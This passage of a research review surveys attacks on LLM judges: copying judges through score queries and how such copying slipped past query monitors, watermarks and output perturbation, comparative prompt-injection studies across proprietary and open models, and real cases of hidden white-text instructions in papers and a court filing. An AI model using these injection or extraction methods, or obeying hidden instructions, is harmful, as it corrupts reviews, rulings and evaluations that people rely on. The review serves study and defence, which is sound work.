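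The training loss that Labunets and colleagues obtained from Google's fine-tuning service revealed no weights, but it was more useful for preparing attacks. Some providers had already limited token probabilities or stopped returning them, but the fine-tuning service exposed much of the same information. Google restricted the service about five months after the researchers reported the problem. Such restrictions also hamper ordinary developers, who need to control the learning rate and batch size.

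### What providers expose now

OpenAI's newest flagship models reveal less than their predecessors did. The API reference page *Create chat completion* still lists logit bias and log probabilities, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they switch reasoning off. Developers can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore provide no log probabilities.

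Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for log probabilities and logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that Google's cloud service had suddenly begun to reject requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

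OpenAI has also tightened its limits on fine-tuning. Since July 2026, it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

None of this stops *JudgeStealer*, which uses only the final score, but log probabilities could make it more efficient. If a judge gives a 7, they might reveal that it put 60% of its probability on 7 and 35% on 8, which is far more informative than the 7 alone. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log probabilities from GPT-5.4, one of the judges in the study, so an attacker might have done better than the researchers.

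### Attempts to detect or spoil the copying

The researchers tested *JudgeStealer* against three kinds of defence. The first, query monitoring, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one and checks whether those distances follow a normal distribution, as an ordinary user's supposedly do. It flags a user whose normality score, W (unrelated to the matrix above), falls below 0.9223. *JudgeStealer*'s queries scored 0.9370 with one copy and 0.9240 with the other. The paper describes both scores as clearly above the threshold, but the second cleared it by only 0.0017. A slightly stricter monitor would have caught it, though the paper does not report how many honest customers that monitor would also have flagged.

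This was also a simulation. The researchers collected all the judges' verdicts in advance and replayed them, so they did not test whether a provider would notice the attack as it happened. Anthropic looks for other signs, such as very large numbers of repetitive prompts, synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. These signs helped it trace campaigns totalling more than 16 million exchanges, but new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and one reseller ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Someone who needs only 600 varied queries would show very few of these signs.

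The second defence retrains the judge's last layer so that its probabilities mislead a model that learns from them, while its answers remain useful. It had almost no effect. The Qwen copy's pairwise agreement fell from 80.3% to 80.1%, and its listwise agreement from 53.8% to 53.1%. This kind of defence is hard to apply to a judge that returns a single number, because a change large enough to mislead the copy would also give paying customers the wrong score.

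The third defence is a watermark, which might prove copying afterwards but can't prevent it. The provider makes the judge slightly favour a secret set of tokens, then tests whether a suspected copy favours them too. A score above 4 on this test counts as detection. The watermarked judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 6.9, but its two copies scored −0.2 and −0.3, so neither was detected. Again, this is probably because a grade contains too few tokens to carry the watermark. A judge that writes long explanations might pass on more of it, but the study doesn't test this.

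All three results come from the attack's own designers, who had no particular reason to tune the defences against it.

### Is a copy a better surrogate?

For someone who wants to manipulate a judge, extraction is worth the effort only if attacks prepared on the copy work better on the original than attacks prepared on an ordinary open model. *JudgeStealer* does not test this, because it stops after measuring agreement. Carlini and colleagues also left attacks that use the stolen weights to future work. *JudgeStealer* cites a 2021 paper in which Xuanli He and colleagues combined extraction with transferred attacks on BERT, an early language model, but BERT classifiers are much smaller than GPT-5.4, so the findings may not carry over.

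A copy that often agrees with the proprietary judge may not share its weaknesses, because the researchers measured agreement on ordinary answers, and attacks use unusual ones. A copy based on Qwen3-1.7B may give the same verdicts as GPT-5.4 on normal essays but react to odd strings of tokens as Qwen does, since its weights are Qwen's with a few adjustments. A gradient search on the copy could easily find Qwen's weaknesses instead of GPT-5.4's.

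Attacks that exploit style have a better chance of working if the copy has learned the judge's stylistic preferences. *JudgeStealer* adds padding to answers to test the copy, but sends the judge only the originals, so the copy never learns directly how the judge treats padding. An attacker could fix this by including some manipulated answers in the queries to the judge.

The closest evidence comes from the training experiments with gpt-oss-120b. Chat models learned to fool it only when the small judges had been trained on its reasoning as well as its scores. *JudgeStealer* usually trains its copies on scores alone, so they may be a poor guide to the original judge's weaknesses, and the judge's reasoning is probably more useful to an attacker than its scores. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct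 Claude's reasoning, though both companies apparently aimed to train better models.

A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could use the same methods to prepare attacks on Qwen3-1.7B before and after training it on GPT-5.4's scores, then send both sets to GPT-5.4 and compare their success rates. They should also include attacks prepared on a larger open model not trained on those scores, because an attacker could use such a model without querying GPT-5.4.

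## Side-by-side tests of proprietary and open-weight judges

The most direct way to compare proprietary and open-weight judges is to run the same attacks on both and count how many succeed. In the tests published since 2025, proprietary judges usually resisted attacks better, but there are striking exceptions.

In most of these tests, the attacker sends a fixed text or improves one through ordinary queries. These attacks don't use the open judge's weights, so public access to them can't explain why it did better or worse. The tests compare models, including their training, size and surrounding filters. They also omit direct gradient attacks, which outsiders can run only on open-weight judges.

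### Tests in which proprietary judges did better

Maloyan and Namiot tried four attacks on three open-weight judges and two proprietary ones. "Basic injection" is a plain command to give a high score, and "rare words" puts a string of obscure words before the command. "Misdirection" precedes the command with text that seems relevant to the task. "Adaptive search" uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the text and keeps the versions that work best. The judges did four tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination of judge, attack and task. The table gives the attack success rates.

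| Judge | Access | Basic injection | Rare words | Misdirection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | open-weight | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | open-weight | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | open-weight | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | API-only | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | API-only | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

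The original error margins were too narrow. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports the same rates with wider margins. For GPT-4 under basic injection, the margin grew from ±3.2 to ±6.5 percentage points. Most of the gap between proprietary and open-weight judges is still too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be.

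The thesis concludes that open models were systematically more vulnerable than proprietary ones. However, the two groups were not closely matched. The open judges had 3 to 27 billion parameters, while the proprietary ones had been their companies' flagship models.

Maloyan and Namiot also tested attacks that had succeeded on one judge against the others. Attacks found by adaptive search on an open judge worked on other open judges 58.3% of the time and on proprietary ones 35.2% of the time. Attacks from a proprietary judge worked on open judges 52.1% of the time and on the other proprietary judge 31.8% of the time. Success evidently depended more on the target judge than on the judge the attack came from.

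The figures for basic injection suggest that success on an open judge did little to predict success on a proprietary one. Of the basic injections that worked on an open judge, 28.7% also worked on a proprietary judge, compared with 31.1% of all basic injections. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by testing them on an open judge first.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, where they hid text in scientific papers. They put it on the last page in white 1-point type, which a person would miss but PDF-conversion software would extract for an AI reviewer. Their 15 strategies disguise the request with misspellings or symbols, present the review as a different task, such as debugging, or cite invented endorsements. The AI reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a total above 20 out of 35 counted as an acceptance.

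Eight open-weight models, run locally, reviewed 200 papers, and five proprietary models reviewed 50. The most effective strategy against each local model raised its acceptance rate by 35 to 86 percentage points. The largest increases for the proprietary models were 0 to 13 percentage points. Mistral-Small did worst, with an average score increase of up to 13.95 points. GPT-5's scores barely changed and GPT-5-mini's rose by up to 1.84 points, but neither model accepted more papers.

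Qwen3-30B was the most resistant local model by score. Its average score mostly changed by −0.8 to +2.3 points, while the worst result for the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro was +2.54. But one strategy based on misspellings raised Qwen3-30B's acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points. A small change in score can raise acceptance this much if many papers start just below the acceptance threshold.

The unequal samples make small differences hard to interpret. With 50 papers, each paper counts for 2 percentage points, so Claude Haiku 4.5's largest increase, 2 points, came from a single paper. The share of empty conference templates, which contain no science, also differed, at 15% of the larger sample and 30% of the smaller one. Neither difference could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between Mistral-Small and GPT-5.

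*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) found the same general pattern in automatic grading. The average attack success rate across five graders and four datasets was 56.9%, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10% on every dataset for two of the three attacks. The researchers think proprietary models resisted better because many of them include dedicated protection against prompt injection, which is plausible but untested. They also found that PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises the injection after each failure, had limited success because a mark alone doesn't show why the injection failed.

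### Frequency and severity in RobustJudge

The evidence is less clear in RobustJudge, the testing framework Li and colleagues present in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. The 2026 version has 15 attacks that need different kinds of feedback.

| Attacks | Feedback needed to prepare them |
|---|---|
| Plain command, escape characters, telling the judge to ignore its context, fake completion, fake reasoning, a combined attack, an empty answer, an answer repeated 128 times | none |
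| AdvEval, PAIR, TAP | the judge's responses |
| Random search, as used by Zheng and colleagues | token probabilities |
| Greedy phrase search, as used by Raina and colleagues | a surrogate's token probabilities |
| GCG, AutoDAN | the weights of the judge or a surrogate |

The eight tasks are translation (600 items); text summarisation, code translation, code summarisation and code generation (300 each); logic (56); mathematics (98); and factual knowledge (134). For each item, the researchers had OpenChat-3.5 write a deliberately poor answer and checked by hand that it was poor. The attacker tries to raise that answer's score in pointwise judging, and to make the judge prefer it to a correct reference answer in pairwise judging.

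Li and colleagues ran all 15 attacks on only four judges, and only for translation. The combined attack, which needs no feedback, did best, with an attack success rate of 94.6% in pointwise judging and 51.1% in pairwise judging. White-box and vocabulary searches did poorly, lowering the average score on all four judges after adjustment for answer quality, although a larger search budget might have improved their results.

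Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise ASR was 74.0% for code summarisation tasks but about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge tasks. These rates include some ordinary mistakes, because the pairwise measure counts every failure to choose the reference answer, even if the judge would have failed without an attack.

The main comparison covers ten judges and seven attacks. Its second measure, the improved score difference rate (iSDR), adjusts the change in score for any change in answer quality.

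| Judge | Access | Average ASR | Average iSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | open-weight | 92.1% | 0.256 |
| GPT-5 | API-only | 82.8% | 0.118 |
| JudgeLM-7B | open-weight, specialised | 76.7% | 0.246 |
| GPT-4o | API-only | 71.3% | lowest of the ten |
| JudgeLM-13B | open-weight, specialised | 62.3% | 0.170 |

GPT-5 looks worse than JudgeLM-7B by ASR and much better by iSDR. For a single answer,

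iSDR = 0.1 × (s_after − s_before) − (q_after − q_before)

where s is the judge's score out of 10 and q is an automatic measure of quality from 0 to 1. For translations, q measures how close the text is in meaning to the reference answer. The subtraction is there because an attack might improve the answer, in which case a higher score would be deserved.

In pointwise judging, the ASR is the share of answers with an iSDR above zero. Suppose an attack raises one answer's score from 3 to 7 and leaves q at 0.40, so the iSDR is 0.40. On another answer, the score stays at 3, but the injected text makes the translation less like the reference, so q falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and the iSDR is 0.03. Both attacks count equally as successes, although the second didn't change the score.

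Li and colleagues count such cases because a good judge should lower its score when an answer gets worse. But a judge that ignores the injection can still end up with a high ASR, which may partly explain GPT-5's 82.8%. Its average iSDR of 0.118 is equivalent to a rise of about 1.2 points out of 10, and some of that may come from lower q instead of higher scores. The result for gpt-oss-120B when the attack told it to ignore its context is much less doubtful, with an ASR of 99.7% and an iSDR of 0.86, equivalent to 8.6 points.

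The researchers conclude that no family of judges is consistently robust. The general-purpose open models had an average iSDR of 0.133, close to GPT-5's, so the proprietary advantage nearly disappears on this measure. Model size may matter among the open judges, since JudgeLM's ASR was 14 percentage points lower with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. But gpt-oss-120B, which is far larger, did worse than both versions.

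### Judges released in late 2026

Newer models have produced both the strongest result in favour of proprietary judges and the clearest result against them.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) put a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5, 2.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 2.3% for GPT-5.6 (1.1% with reasoning switched on). It reversed 77.3% for the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B.

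That gap is very large, but Qwen3.5-4B was the only open chat model in the test, and it is much smaller than the models it was compared with. The study also covers 14 decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. Being behind an API did not guarantee that these models were safe. Subramanian reached DReX-Max, Jev and Mercury-Decide through an API, and the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 23.3% of Jev's and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's. For Clef, whose weights Cloudflare has published, the rate was 17.7%, lower than Jev's.

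In October 2026, *Same Attack, Different Judge* by Li and colleagues compared two proprietary judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with three recent open-weight models, GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The proprietary judges did worse. All five received the same attacks and the same policy through the same relay service. The table gives the share of correctly flagged items that each judge passed after the attack.

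| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request reframed as a request for a general explanation | 56% | 54% | 15% to 28% |
| Phishing email with forged safety verdicts | 33% | 28% | 8% to 11% |

In the first test, the GPT judges may not have been wrong to pass the message. The added sentence is only a question about why someone might do the harmful thing, which could have a harmless answer, and the judges may have taken it literally. The researchers did not check how an assistant would have responded.

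The errors in the phishing test are harder to excuse, because the emails were still phishing. The GLM judges also caught more phishing emails when there was no attack, at 77% to 81% compared with 61% and 64% for the others. Random variation can't explain the difference, since the five judges changed their verdict on only 1.5% to 5.2% of emails when given the same email again. But the test covered only one type of attack on one collection of emails. Plain commands to the judge, which most earlier tests relied on, had almost no effect on any of the five judges in the moderation test.

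### What the success rates count

Each of these studies defines success differently.

| Study | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | the score changes by at least 2 points, or the verdict changes |
| Li and colleagues, RobustJudge, pointwise | the quality-adjusted score rises by any amount |
| Li and colleagues, RobustJudge, pairwise | the judge does not choose the reference answer |
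| Subramanian | a correct verdict becomes wrong |
| Li and colleagues, *Same Attack, Different Judge* | a harmful item that the judge had flagged now passes |

The last two studies count only items that the judge got right before the attack. This avoids attributing the judge's ordinary mistakes to the attack, but it also tests a poor judge on fewer items, perhaps only the obvious ones.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of success matters in jailbreak research. The attack success rate (ASR) in these studies is usually the share of a model's answers that an automatic evaluator labels harmful. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

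Eight evaluators then judged the same answers from two attacked models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. According to a human annotator, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3, too close to tell the models apart. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-2 look safer, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. The attack success rate also depended on the cut-off for harm. With one set of ratings from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a 3 counted as harmful and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

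In June 2026, Gao found an even wider spread on 596 answers that three people had labelled. The human majority labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically to recognise harmful answers, with three general-purpose models given a short rubric. The third column in the table is derived from Gao's figures for precision and recall, and the last column shows how often harmless text around a harmful answer reversed a correct verdict.

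| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Share of all answers called harmful | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 53% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 36% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 3% | 100% |

A researcher who used these judges to measure a jailbreak could therefore report a success rate from 3% to 53% for the same answers. Two people examined 80 of the reversed cases and confirmed that the harmful content was still there. In many cases, a single sentence of refusal before the harmful text fooled the general-purpose judges.

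All four judges have open weights, so access doesn't explain the differences among them. Specialised training probably explains much of the classifier's advantage, although the classifier is also the largest of the four. The 100% figure for Qwen2.5-3B comes from only 16 answers. Specialisation doesn't always help. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, one sentence describing the email as a training example made Llama Guard 3, a specialised safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

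### Are proprietary judges safer?

The evidence suggests that large proprietary models resist familiar, fixed injections better than small open models do. It doesn't show that keeping the weights secret causes this difference, because the two groups also differ in several other ways.

Size is the most obvious difference between the proprietary and open judges, but it can't be the whole explanation for their results. The open judges that did badly mostly had 3 to 32 billion parameters, but Gemma-3-27B did little better than Gemma-3-4B, and gpt-oss-120B did worse than much smaller models.

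Differences in the models' ages can bias a comparison in either direction. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were older than the open models that Maloyan and Namiot tested, but still did better. Providers can also change a proprietary model without notice, so test results for it may soon be out of date.

Hidden filters are harder to account for because a provider may screen requests before they reach the model, and an outsider who sees a failed attack can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped it. Filters can also distort an experiment. In one test, Li and colleagues used a language model to translate harmful requests into Chinese, and it silently refused 43% of them. As a result, the attack seemed to succeed on 23% to 38% of requests with the LLM judges and only 8% with Jev. The gap disappeared once the researchers had all the translations.

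The effort put into the attack can also change which model looks safer. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) attacked general-purpose models with prompt injections, then improved the injections using only the models' text responses.

| Model | Access | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | open-weight | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | API-only | 32.1% | 87.5% |
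| GPT-4o | API-only | 23.2% | 75.0% |

Before the injections were optimised, both proprietary models looked safer than Llama. Afterwards, GPT-4o was as vulnerable as Llama, and GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable. A test that uses only fixed injections could therefore overstate the advantage of models trained against well-known attacks. These models were not acting as judges. However, BITE, the style attack that learns from a judge's scores, was tested on judges and raised scores by similar amounts on proprietary and open ones.

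### Attacking the same judge at every level of access

To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to attack the same weights several times, changing only what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access that would suit such a test: full access to the weights, queries that return logits, and queries that return only the final output. A fuller test would add an attacker who never queries the judge, and would separate attackers who see only a verdict from those who see a numerical score.

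Researchers could run an open-weight judge on their own computers and build a restricted interface for each level of access. Every attacker would know the same prompt, start from the same submissions and be allowed the same edits. The judge would then rescore each finished submission several times, so that a lucky score during the search would not count as a success.

*The Attacker Moves Second* puts GCG at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. That is feasible on a downloaded model but expensive and conspicuous through an API. Researchers could give every attacker the same number of queries, which would show how much the extra information from the weights helps, or the same amount of money, which would come closer to showing what real attackers gain from it. They could also send the finished attacks to the same model on a provider's API to see whether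 the provider's filters stop any of them.

No one appears to have run this whole experiment on an LLM judge, but several studies have run parts of it. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li and colleagues ran the same search twice, once using the judge's probabilities and once using only its decisions. Out of 50 requests, the search with probabilities got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, while the search with only decisions got 4 past Jev and 14 past GPT-6 Astra. Successful searches against Jev took a median of 4 queries with probabilities and 6 without them. But each search was limited to eight queries and nine phrases, which left little room for better information to help. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were also only estimates that it wrote itself.

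*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* made a similar comparison with longer searches. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B was 61.4% with log probabilities and 75.0% with text alone. On GPT-4o, the rates were 76.8% with log probabilities and 75.0% with text alone. The text-only method prompts the model to compare two versions of the attack and uses its answer to guide the search. An outsider could not get this comparison from a judge that returns only verdicts, but could get it by querying the same model as an ordinary customer.

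*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared ordinary GCG with a version that chooses replacement tokens at random, and found that gradients helped little against AI agents. They seem to have helped more in Gao's tests, where the gradient attack on the HarmBench classifier did far better than a search guided by the classifier's probabilities. But that search could only choose from a fixed set of wrappers, while the gradient attack could use any 20 tokens. Repeating the 20-token search with probabilities but no gradients would show how much of the difference came from access to the weights.

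## Attempts to manipulate evaluators in use

In most tests so far, the researchers chose the judge and wrote its prompt. People who want a more favorable verdict from a deployed system usually can't do either, and may not know whether it uses an LLM judge.

### A commercial judge with hidden workings

In the last experiment in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li and colleagues attacked two evaluation services from Alibaba Cloud, the standard PAI-Judge and PAI-Judge Plus. PAI-Judge scores an answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and adds an overall score. Alibaba Cloud did not reveal which version of the model it ran, what prompt it used, how it combined the scores or whether it filtered submissions.

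The researchers first sent PAI-Judge five fixed injections, such as a plain command and a fake completion of the judge's task, along with text prepared by PAIR. The scores barely changed. Without access to the system's internals, the researchers couldn't tell whether a filter had removed the injections or they had failed to affect the model. The list of attacks sent to PAI-Judge also doesn't include the combined attack, which was the most effective in their laboratory tests.

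Next they searched for an attack on the service itself. Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer, keeping its errors and using only the returned scores as a guide. This gave no stable gain in score. A different search might have done better, since BITE also uses only scores and raised scores on every proprietary judge in its tests.

The researchers then added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the rewritten answer, and the scores varied widely with the length of the submission. On PAI-Judge, the average of the five separate scores ranged from about 3 to 8, and the overall score from about 4 to 8. On PAI-Judge Plus, the average came close to 9 at about 610 characters, while the overall score fell to about 1 at 1,005 characters and again at 1,585. At 2,000 characters, all these scores were between 8 and 8.5.

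An attacker who can query the service repeatedly could try many lengths and keep the one that scores highest. An attacker with only one attempt would risk lowering the overall score to 1. The researchers don't report how much scores varied when they submitted identical text twice, so some of the change may be noise. They also don't report adding the irrelevant text to the original answer, which would have shown whether the rewriting had any effect.

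These results come from one flawed answer. The 2026 version of the paper calls the experiment a "single-instance case study" and warns against treating it as an aggregate result. Its abstract is less careful, presenting the attack as able to inflate both services' scores substantially. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, for at least one answer, the scores depended heavily on how much irrelevant text came after it. Li and colleagues shared their findings with the PAI team.

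### A contest to make judges disagree

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, ran a contest to attack LLM judges called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All". Entrants submitted short essays, each marked by several judges, and did better the more the judges disagreed.

Maloyan and Namiot, who analysed the leading entries, do not name the judges in their description of the contest. Entrants would have learned less from a score based on disagreement than from each judge's mark. Suppose three judges all give an essay 5. An edit that changes the marks to 9, 5 and 5 produces the same spread as one that changes them to 1, 5 and 5. The entrant would learn that the edit had made the judges disagree, but not which judge had changed its mark or in which direction.

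The winning entry, which scored 30.010, began with a long string of rare words, then told the judge to return a preset mark instead of evaluating the essay. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that the rare words overload the judge and make it more likely to follow the command. Their experiments give this little support, since adding rare words made a plain command less effective on all five judges they tested.

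The scoring rule may explain the win better. An injection that made every judge give the same mark would have scored badly. The winning text mentioned two marks, 0 and 9, so judges that followed different parts of it could give very different marks. If the rare words made judges follow the injection less reliably, that could also have helped.

Nearly all the other effective entries also contained an explicit command to give a particular mark. Many used special characters, blocks of code or odd formatting to make the command look separate from the essay, and some presented it as coming from an authority such as the system. Most used difficult vocabulary or syntax. Entrants had no reason to make the text look natural, since the contest invited them to attack. The contest is good evidence that outsiders can make a panel of judges disagree, but it did not measure whether they can get a high mark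 from one particular judge, which is what an author or a student needs.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Authors have also tried, uninvited, to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, journalists reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The authors came from 14 institutions, and some hid the instructions in white text. One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules, since many venues forbid them to give manuscripts to AI tools.

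Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes a commentary by Zhicheng Lin, who counted 18 papers with hidden prompts and rejected the defence that they were meant to catch reviewers using AI. Lin argued that instructions which consistently ask for praise look more like attempts to influence the review. That seems right, because someone who only wanted to catch a reviewer using AI could hide a request for an unusual but harmless phrase and look for it in the review. A request for praise is also a poor test, because a favourable review could come from a person who liked the paper.

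In the clearest case so far, a paper that had already passed peer review contained instructions to AI reviewers. The Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published the paper, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, in October 2026. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed out the instructions on LinkedIn. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the instructions were to give an immediate positive review and mention nothing negative. Neither the lead author nor the university answered requests for comment.

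Taylor & Francis investigated and retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on 19 November. The publisher said the authors had confirmed inserting the prompt into a revised version of the manuscript. They had put it in the data-availability statement in white, one-point type. Typesetting may have replaced this with the journal's ordinary font, which would explain why the instructions were readable in the published article.

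Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers assigned to them, authors who try to game the system, and publishers who leave steps such as final copyediting to machines. Final copyediting, at least, should have caught the instructions. But nobody has reported that an AI reviewer read the manuscript, let alone obeyed the instructions. The authors added them to a revised version, so the journal had probably already considered the paper once without them and might have accepted it anyway.

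Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates problems in published research, found another case by searching Google Scholar for prompts of this kind "out of general curiosity". He opened one of the preprints in the results, looked for a word common in prompt injections, and zoomed in on a tiny text box inside a figure, where the text was the same colour as the surrounding graph. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), the text was a prompt for a balanced but ultimately favourable review. Such a review would arouse less suspicion than unqualified praise.

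Brown reported the text on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research, and saw no reasonable way to read it except as an instruction to an AI reviewer. The later journal version did not contain the text box, but that doesn't show whether it was in the manuscript that reviewers saw. There is no evidence that an AI system read the text.

### Hidden text in a court filing

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a motion for default, a request to win because the other side had failed to respond properly. A clerk had already refused one such request.

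Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* for 404 Media, reported that Elliott had hidden instructions in a legal motion using white 3-point type. In them, Elliott instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. The instructions appeared under the heading and again at the end, and part of the text also appeared in a second filing.

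A person at the court found the hidden content without any special software, after noticing that the two filings had more white space than Elliott's others and examining them closely. The court ordered Elliott to explain why it should not impose a sanction, and Elliott hid nonsense in the reply. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed two more documents with hidden content, a short greeting in one and a link to a video in the other.

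At the hearing, Elliott described the original instructions as an audit of the court's AI systems. Some earlier orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reviewing the filings. Elliott said the text in the second filing was a copying mistake and the later messages were a joke. *prompt injection*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Moody on the website Techdirt, quotes the judge's account of these explanations.

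Elliott later told Koebler that the instructions could do no harm, because either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever discover them, or it had one and they would confirm this. But the court discovered the text without using AI. If an AI system had obeyed the instructions, the output would have favoured Elliott without revealing how the court had produced it. As with the manuscripts, a harmless request for an unusual phrase would have been a better way to check for AI use.

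On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. issued a 14-page decision revoking Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now file on paper or in person, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026). The sanction also prevents this particular attack, because white text is lost when a document is printed on white paper.

Spader said that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings or decide cases, so the instructions could not have worked on the court. But the lawyers on the other side, or anyone else involved, might have used an AI tool to analyse the documents. The judge objected to hiding the instructions because parties must make their arguments openly so that the other side can answer them. Spader did not object to litigants using AI, and praised its potential to help people who can't afford a lawyer.

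In Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Brendan Palfreyman, the lawyer who drew public attention to the case, calls it the first documented prompt injection attack on a US court. Masnick and Moody mention lawyers who had already tried the same thing in a Brazilian labour court earlier in 2026 and were fined.

Attempts like these may be more likely to succeed in future, because some courts are starting to use AI tools to summarise documents. In 2025, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that hidden text could bias such a summary without the judge seeing the text. A biased summary would be harder to catch than a biased verdict, since a judge who reads it may still believe the decision is entirely their own. Lawyers who tried hidden prompts on several AI models found that some flagged the text and others did not.

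### Rules against hidden text, and venues that plant it

The retraction shows that Taylor & Francis treats hidden instructions as a breach of its policies even after publication. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. Explicit rules like these fill a gap identified in a study of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors, described by Tomorrow's Publisher. The study concluded that existing rules on research misconduct did not clearly cover manipulation aimed at AI, and called for more explicit policies. It also found that 80% of participants wanted more openness about the use of AI in peer review.

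A blanket ban on hidden text would also affect conference organizers, because at least one conference has used it. In July 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to a report that scientists were objecting to a conference's use of hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews.

To set this sort of trap, organisers can add an invisible instruction to each paper before sending it out, asking any AI system to include a particular phrase in its review. If the phrase turns up in the review, the reviewer probably gave the paper to an AI tool. The phrase has to be rare enough that a person would be unlikely to write it by chance, and using a different phrase for each paper makes a coincidence even less likely.

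The organisers use the same technique as the dishonest authors, but they ask for a recognisable mark in the review rather than a better verdict. This partly answers the objection that organisers are doing what they forbid authors to do. It doesn't answer Spader's point about secrecy, because reviewers don't know about the organisers' text either, unless the organisers announce in advance that some papers will contain it.

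Traps can also harm innocent people. An AI tool that detects the hidden instruction may attribute it to the paper's authors, and a reviewer who trusts the tool may accuse them of misconduct. A blind reviewer's screen reader may read the instruction aloud. Traps also miss reviewers whose AI tools ignore the instruction or warn them about it, so a review without the phrase isn't proof that a person wrote it.

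Traps also conflict with an obvious protection against dishonest authors, which is to compare a document's extracted text with the visible page and remove anything invisible. A reviewer's software that did this would remove the organisers' hidden instruction along with any from the authors. A conference could avoid part of the problem by checking submissions for hidden text before adding its own.

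For research on LLM judges, the organisers' traps have one advantage over the cases involving authors and litigants, because when the requested phrase appears in a review, it is good evidence that an AI system read the hidden text and followed its instruction. However, this shows only that a model will add a harmless phrase, and the same model might refuse to change its verdict.

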